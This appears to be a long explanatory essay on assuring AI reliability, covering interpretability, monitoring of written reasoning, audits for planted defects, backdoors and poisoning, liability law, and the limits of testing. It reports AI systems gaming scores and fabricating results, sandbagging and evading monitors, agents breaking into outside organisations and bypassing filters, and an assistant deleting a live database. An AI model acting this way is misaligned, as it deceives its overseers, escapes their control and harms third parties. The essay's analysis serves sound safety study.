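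The team then tested whether the model uses what the lens displays. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens though neither the question nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to those for China.

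Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a case of fabrication. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was typing the false values.

An experiment with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence, because it measures an effect. The researchers gave Haiku 27 long records in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code, and asked for a short progress report on each. A second model scored the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Haiku averaged 0.25. The researchers then trained it only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, and its average fell to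 0.07. When they removed the internal patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the average rose back to 0.22. So most of the gain in honesty depended on patterns that the lens can detect.

The patterns the lens reads represent a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on them. Without these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero.

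The lens therefore shows little of much that a model does. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. Claude then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish. An inspector relying on the lens would have wrongly predicted French. Anthropic says that simple factual recall also largely bypasses the patterns the lens detects. If so, the lens may show nothing unusual when a model makes up the page number of a judgment.

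Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching the lens is enough to catch bad behaviour. Training might make a harmful habit so automatic that it bypasses the readable patterns, and the lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Nanda, who works for a competitor but wrote at Anthropic's invitation, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to help auditors think of possibilities to check, but also to miss things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

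### What the model writes while it works

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is the main reason to hope that the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer, at least on hard tasks. Developers use monitors, usually other models, to read these steps and flag signs of misconduct.

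Pan and colleagues warn that a model's written steps can still misrepresent how it reached an answer, even when the answer is correct. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers measured how often this happens by adding hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Inspecting written reasoning may work better on harder tasks, since a model can answer some easier questions without writing anything down. Models also describe their own methods badly. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in their part of the commentary, cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with its actual method. They point out that people, too, often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

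OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this kind of monitoring had become less effective. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains, scoring 60.9% on that measure compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast.

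OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It also stresses that the evasion findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security limits less often than Sol in its other tests. Both points are fair, but monitors are needed to catch the misbehavior that does occur, and they have become less effective at catching it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that watch all of the model's tool use inside the company and page staff who can stop a job. These monitors still rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, a method that OpenAI says has become less effective.

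The trend may continue because of how companies build models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Astra uses looped Transformers. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more work per token without writing that work down. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody can read the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had already co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring models' reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

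Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model is misbehaving than that it isn't. If a model writes that it plans to fake a result, a supervisor has good reason to stop it. But the more control a model has over what it writes, the less a supervisor can conclude from reasoning that shows no sign of a problem.

### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. For example, one unit of a network might receive two sensor readings, a and b, and compute 2a − b, or zero if the result is negative. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. An alarm that sounds whenever the output is above 1 will therefore sound for every pair of readings in those ranges.

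Proofs are harder for larger networks because each unit can either pass on its value or give zero. A proof about a network with 300 units could have to deal with 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, although good software can rule out most of them early. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues worked on a family of 45 experimental networks for warning aircraft of collisions, each with 300 units and about 13,000 weights. They proved, among other properties, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

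Later software has handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but it usually proves something much narrower, that no tiny change to one particular picture will change its label. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't apply to other pictures. A language model with 13 billion weights is a million times larger than one of Katz's networks.

The need for an exact statement of what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than size. "Straight ahead and approaching" is easy to express in terms of a collision-warning network's inputs, but "never cite a judgment that doesn't exist" is not easy to express this way, because whether a judgment exists depends on court records, not on anything in the prompt or the weights. Some researchers still hope to give AI systems mathematical guarantees, under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", but Bloomfield and Rushby consider these proposals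 speculative.

### Looking for a planted defect

A good way to test inspectors is to give them a machine with a known defect and see whether they find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 language models. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations, and then trained it not to confess when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and they ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

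| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that changes internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for answers, which the tested model completes | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the tested model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
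| A helper model that writes many pieces of plain text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools worked only by varying the text given to the model. Tools that read or changed its internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on harder ones they often made no difference or made results worse. One reason was that the agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to tell useful evidence from noise, or guessed wrong despite a good clue. Experienced people or a stronger model might do better with the same tools.

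Repeating the best audit would help less than its average success rate of 58% suggests. That average covers four groups of models of equal size. The audit succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time in the two groups that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which implies an average of only about 31% in the two groups that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. An auditor who fails with a model of the second kind will probably fail again, so five runs would find the behaviour less often than the roughly 99% expected if every run had an independent 58% chance of success.

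Human investigators have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that concealed their abilities classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train the models.

These exercises were artificially hard because their organisers deliberately made the defects difficult to find. But they were also easier than a real audit in that AuditBench's investigator knew there was a defect and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, while a real auditor has to decide whether there is a defect at all.

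Better tools should improve these rates, but there is a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some defects that no inspector with realistic computing power could detect. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and, for certain simple kinds of network, holds even if the inspector has all the weights. Nobody has shown that such a defect exists in a frontier model. Still, the proof means that inspecting the finished weights can't rule out sabotage by whoever trained the model, so assurance against it has to come from control over the training.

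### Rudin's case for readable models

One response to such limited inspection is to use only models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Using records from Florida, Rudin and her colleagues trained a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS and simple enough to state in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age.

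Rudin rejects the common remedy of adding a second model to explain the first. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, its explanation is wrong in the tenth, and the person affected can't tell whether that case is theirs. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts such as ages, convictions or blood tests.

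A readable model also lets people challenge a decision. If a clerk types in the wrong number of convictions, Rudin's rule lets the defendant see that the number matters and have it corrected. A secret or unreadable model gives him no such opportunity, even if its average record is excellent.

But readable models can't do every job. No one has found a short rule for reading a mammogram or drafting a discharge letter. Rudin's argument is very strong when a short rule performs as well as a complex model, because there is then little excuse for using a model people can't read. If no readable model comes close, someone has to decide whether good results are enough to justify trusting one that can't be fully inspected.

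### The case for shown reliability

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that AI systems can be trusted even if they cannot be fully inspected. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is not settled. Theories of how a treatment works have often been wrong, so London puts more weight on careful tests of whether it works.

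Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process behind it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from checks of the software, tests under changed conditions, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Even if an algorithm correctly predicts that an operation would prolong a patient's life, the patient may not want it.

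A case from the 1990s supports both sides. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home would have been dangerous. A neural network was more accurate on the same records, but the researchers decided against using it because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

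Testing the model on old records would never have exposed the fault, because the model was right about those records. London could reply that a proper trial, in which the model's advice decided who went home, would have exposed it, but patients would have been harmed in the process. In this case, reading the rules exposed the fault without that harm, because a doctor who saw the rule knew at once that it was absurd.

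### Where the drug analogy holds

A drug trial doesn't require a known mechanism because it holds so much else constant. It tests one product at a stated dose in a defined group of patients, and the licence covers that use. Later pills contain the same molecule, and human bodies change very slowly.

Some AI systems fit this pattern well. The software in the Swedish breast-screening trial did one job on one kind of image, for women in a screening programme. As long as a hospital keeps the same version and uses similar scanners, there is good reason to expect similar results. Software can also be checked more completely than a drug, because anyone with the model's file can confirm that every bit matches the version in the trial, while a chemist tests only a sample of pills for purity.

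Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no fixed dose or patient group. Its input may be a one-line question or a thousand pages of records, from a specialist or a frightened parent. Its maker also replaces old versions with new ones. Even with the same weights, new instructions or a new search tool can change what the system does, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested after every such change. A hospital that uses the model over the internet usually can't check the model file and has to take the maker's word that nothing has changed. Some models also behave differently when they appear to be under test.

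Doctors prescribe drugs for uses that no trial has covered. They can partly predict the effects, because the drug acts on the same organs whatever it is prescribed for. An AI model's success at summarising notes is a much poorer guide to how well it will calculate doses.

A hospital could restore the analogy by holding the version, instructions, tools and task constant and running a trial of that combination. The trial would provide evidence only for that product in that role, and the hospital would have to test again after an update. It would lose much of the convenience of a general-purpose model, but it would not need to understand the weights.

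How rare failures must be depends on the role. Patients accept drugs with serious side effects far more common than one in a billion because they are already ill and the alternatives may be worse. Testing alone can't establish the failure rates required of aircraft systems. It must be supported by a near-complete understanding of the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is currently infeasible for machine learning. A trial can therefore justify letting a model advise a doctor on a fixed task, but it can't justify giving a model sole control of a reactor's emergency shutdown, even when combined with current inspection methods.

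## How do faults enter an AI system, and how does it fail?

The results of a trial hold only as long as the system acquires no new faults. An AI system can acquire them at any stage, from the collection of its training text to the latest change in its instructions. Engineers classify faults by how they arose so that they can prevent them, and lawyers do the same to decide who pays.

### Random or systematic, manufacturing or design

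Engineers distinguish random faults, such as a corroded contact, from systematic faults, which every copy shares. American lawyers draw a similar distinction. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law (reprinted in part in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*), a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. In a well-known 1944 case, a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, though nearly all bottles of that design were sound.

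A product has a design defect when its design creates more risk than benefit, so the defect affects every unit. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a common test requires the injured person to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer and affordable.

For a boiler, the two classifications roughly agree. A cracked plate is a random fault and a manufacturing defect, and a safety valve that is too small for the boiler is a systematic fault and a design defect. A language model's faults are harder to classify. Suppose a model recommends twice the right dose of one rare drug. Every copy has the same weights, so no copy differs from the others. But the maker intended the doses to be correct, and training produced something else. A lawyer could argue that the whole production run departs from its intended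 design, like a batch of cakes all made with salt instead of sugar.

The patient must prove different things depending on whether the fault is called a manufacturing defect or a design defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, and "give accurate answers" is barely precise enough to count as a design. To prove a design defect, the patient has to propose a better design. Nobody can say which weights the maker should have changed, but people did design the system around the model, so the patient can point to a simple program that compares each dose with a table. This makes the design claim easier to prove in many cases.

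The double dose better fits the engineer's category of systematic fault, even though it may look random if only some of the model's answers contain it. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that distinguishes failures that look random from those that look systematic. They run each task several times, calculate the share p of successful runs, and score consistency as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has an average consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Both succeed 90% of the time overall, but a hospital can avoid using the first agent for the task it fails. The second agent's failures resemble random failures from wear, but replacing it with a fresh copy would not help.

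### Europe's new liability rules

European law applies the same test to manufacturing and design defects. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's machine or the maker's servers. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules apply to earlier ones.

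Several provisions suit products that nobody can fully inspect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person shows that it is likely, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the maker refuses. The European Union adds in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. Warnings can't make a defective product safe, and that includes a line under the chat window about possible mistakes. For products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find one unit defective because another from the same production series was, and copies of a model clearly form such a series.

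The maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product. This may be its best defence, and it is plausible for a model with billions of weights. The patient could reply that a few test questions about the drug would have revealed the double dose, even if inspecting the weights would not. The defence should therefore work best for faults that appear only under conditions nobody could reasonably have thought to test. The maker can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

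The Directive leaves out some high-stakes harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost private data. Someone who loses a lawsuit or goes to prison because of a fabrication has to rely on other laws.

Information is also not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper column was not a defective product under the old rules, even though it told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether the answer was information or a software malfunction, because the Directive does not settle this. In the United States, at least one court has treated an entire chatbot as a product, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026).

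People can bring claims against companies under a directive only through national law, and several countries are late. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026 (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria had a ministry draft but no government bill before parliament, according to a software maker's blog post (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Britain is at an earlier stage. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which runs until 14 January 2027, also proposes treating software and AI systems as products.

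### Training data

Much training text comes from the Web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can plant a fault in a future model by publishing text there. Researchers call this poisoning. Many assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be very hard for large models because they train on so much of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This was true at all four sizes they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

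Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. If 250 of a collection's 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Ordinary tests of the finished model would also miss the fault, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input. The finding may not apply to frontier models or to behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, and later training may weaken the planted behaviour.

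### Training rewards

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. No test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results.

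The fault was in the requirements, where Bloomfield and Rushby also locate the causes of modern aircraft accidents. The hardware and code worked as intended, and training produced the behavior that was rewarded. More tests of the kind OpenAI already had would not have exposed the fault.

### Arithmetic and hardware

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

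A model adds up billions of numbers for every token. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions, which can slightly change the rounded result. This usually has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice.

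Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, set it to always pick the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, but in a prescription the difference could be between 5 mg and 50 mg. After the team made the arithmetic independent of other users' requests, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

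Chips also fail outright, and the worst failures occur when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors. Hardware caused most of them, and Meta attributed six to these silent errors, a count that excludes any it did not notice.

A random fault in one chip can become a systematic fault in the product. If the chip produces a wrong number during training and this changes the weights, every copy of the model has the altered weights. Later training probably corrects most small errors of this kind, but nobody can confirm that by looking at the finished weights.

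### Serving

After training, the maker runs the model for its users on many machines at once, which engineers call serving. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three separate bugs in the company's serving systems made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025.

One bug sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English text. The last bug involved both rounding and a hidden fault in the software that prepares programs for the chips, and it made a routine for quickly finding the most likely tokens sometimes miss the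 top one.

Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company needed weeks to separate the three causes.

The model's weights were sound throughout, so a hospital that compared the file bit by bit with the version used in a trial would have found no difference. Yet users of the same model received answers of different quality depending on which machine responded. This is the closest AI comes to a traditional manufacturing defect, because only some of the machines departed from the intended design.

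### Instructions and tools

A maker can also change a system's behaviour without retraining the model, because the model receives standing instructions with every request. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The company said that an update to the bot's surrounding code, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. Some of those posts were extremist. The company said the underlying model was not the cause.

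Tools can introduce faults in the same way. Pan and colleagues warn that a changed data format, an updated document collection or an overly broad permission can undermine a capable model. Suppose a hospital laboratory switches from reporting blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A normal value of 100 becomes 5.6. A model still set up for the old unit would treat a healthy patient as close to death, even though neither the model nor the laboratory had made an error.

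### Four levels of failure

The production stages show where a fault enters. Pan and colleagues classify failures by where they appear when the system is running:

- Component: the model, its data or its machines produce a wrong result, such as a fabricated dose.
- Operating loop: each output may look plausible, but the agent chooses the wrong tool, relies on outdated notes, skips a check, repeats a failed action without limit or asks for help too late.
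- Conduct: the agent exceeds its authority, deceives somebody or does damage that nobody can undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.
- Network: several agents, or the organisation that runs them, fail together. Details disappear as one agent summarises for the next, copies of one model confirm each other's mistakes, or nobody is watching.

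These levels help in choosing a remedy, since a more accurate model will not stop an agent whose account lets it delete databases. But one incident can involve several levels. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Anyone who examined the search program, the model and the technician separately might find no failure.

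### A failure-modes table for medication orders

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method for finding such problems before they cause an accident. Analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, why, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what would limit the harm. The table applies FMEA to an imaginary AI system that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign, with one row for each of the four levels.

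| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component: the draft contains a wrong dose | The record lacks the patient's weight, and the model supplies a plausible one | Overdose or ineffective treatment | A program compares every number in the draft with the record | The system can't submit a draft if a number has no source; a separate program enforces maximum doses |
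| Operating loop: the draft relies on an old medication list | The request for the current list timed out, and the agent used a saved copy | The patient gets a drug that a doctor has stopped, or two drugs that interact | A program checks the date and time of the list | No draft without a current list; after a second timeout, the system alerts a nurse |
| Conduct: the agent signs an order itself | Its account has a doctor's permissions, and its instructions tell it to clear the queue | The patient gets a drug that no doctor approved | A daily search finds orders without a doctor's login | The agent's account can write drafts but can't sign or send them |
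| Network: an AI reviewer approves a wrong dose | The reviewer is a copy of the same model and sees only a summary that omits kidney disease | Both checks fail, on every ward that uses them | Pharmacists check a random sample against full records | The reviewer gets the full record, and a pharmacist approves high-risk drugs |

Working through a row with numbers shows whether its controls are enough. Suppose a child who weighs 12 kg should receive 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, or 180 mg. If the draft lists 1,800 mg, a program with a limit of 1,000 mg per dose blocks it. If the model instead swaps the digits of the weight and calculates for 21 kg, the draft lists 315 mg, which is under the limit, so only the comparison with the record catches the error.

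Analysts traditionally score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For an AI system, the frequency score is often a guess. Pan and colleagues also point out that most of an agent's failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the rows that matter most. For instance, a spelling error should not rank above an unsigned opioid order just because it happens every day. A larger weakness is that the table includes only failures that somebody has thought of.

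### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked its systems, and it disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, which it was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI published its findings in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

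METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

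The agents were capable, but they failed in conduct because they acted against a company that was no part of their task. METR's conclusion also fits what is known about training rewards. Training that rewards a high score favours any behaviour that raises the score, which may include studying the scorer. But this explanation is an inference, and a brief investigation can't establish what in the agents' training led to the attack.

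Pan and colleagues regard break-ins during hacking tests as failures at all four levels. The agent finds a way out, continues beyond the intended boundary, affects real systems without permission and exposes weak oversight of the test. The timing supports the last point, since the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But testers reduce or switch off ordinary safeguards in such tests, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often a released product would do the same.

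Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

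OpenAI paused some of its training in August and strengthened its controls, but the problem continued. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools.

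The new European liability rules would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under them. They also exempt a maker that proves it never marketed the product or put it into service, which may cover an agent still being tested. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the incidents with agents, including calls for liability for harm before a product's release.

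### Why one fault reaches every user

Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of not knowing that two drugs interact dangerously. On average ten of them won't know, and the number will rarely be below three or above twenty. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely on one model, which has a 1% chance of the same gap. The average is still ten, but there is now a 99% chance that none of them get the wrong advice and a 1% chance that all of them do.

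Giving every doctor the same wrong advice is more dangerous than the average error rate suggests. If only ten doctors are wrong, colleagues and pharmacists who know better can correct them, but if all doctors get the same wrong advice, a dangerous drug combination starts to look like normal practice. Agents that check one another can also share errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

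A fault can spread faster when a model is delivered online. A carmaker's faulty part reaches customers over months, as they buy the cars, but a company can replace an online model for all its users within days. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash as a warning about updates. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its security software and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand.

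The same channel can deliver a repair just as quickly. Nobody could have replaced every defective boiler on the Mississippi in a day, but OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o once it had decided to. Withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done on its advice. Makers can limit the damage by giving an update to a few users first, if they measure the right thing. OpenAI did try its update on a small group, but the figures it looked at were good and did not reveal the flattery.

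One advantage of shared faults is that a single confirmed case is evidence about every other copy. If a hospital traces a wrong dose to the model, every other hospital using that version needs to check for the same fault, but those hospitals will learn of it only if the first hospital or the model's maker tells them.

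## Can testing show that an AI system is safe enough?

Testing is the obvious approach to a system that nobody can fully inspect, because testers only need to see its inputs and outputs. It can catch errors, such as a wrong drug dose, before they reach a patient. How much testers can conclude depends mainly on how many cases they try.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of consultations, and the consultations are independent of one another. The chance that n test consultations all go well is

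(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean cases, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes surprising. The usual cut-off for "surprising" is a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n trials without failing, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. The 95% is how often, at a minimum, such a test would expose a system with a higher failure rate, not the probability that this system's rate is below 3/n.

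To claim at most one dangerous error in 10,000 consultations, the hospital needs 30,000 clean cases, meaning cases without a dangerous error. If a doctor takes 20 minutes to check each one, that is 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. This is expensive but possible. If one case goes wrong, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the hospital needs about 47,000 cases. Claiming less than one failure per billion hours, the level that aviation requires for catastrophic failures, would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years.

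Public safety tests for language models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to try to provoke harmful output. If a model produces nothing harmful in 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful responses could still be one in 174. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, and if a model produces nothing harmful on it, the true rate could still be one in 701. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would produce nothing harmful in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

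*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such a rate by the number of queries to estimate how many harmful outputs a system would produce in use. At one in 701, a service with a million queries a day would produce about 1,400 harmful outputs daily. Ordinary use should produce fewer, because testers choose prompts likely to cause them, but a test of 2,100 prompts that finds no harmful outputs can't establish how many fewer.

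When a test turns up failures, the makers also want to know how many kinds they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop looking. As testing proceeds, the rule gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will produce a new kind of failure, and testers stop once this limit is low enough. The limit remains valid however often they check the results, whereas an ordinary confidence limit can mislead testers who keep checking and stop when the results happen to look good. The rule covers only new kinds of failure, so the makers still have to deal with the failures they have already found.

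### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

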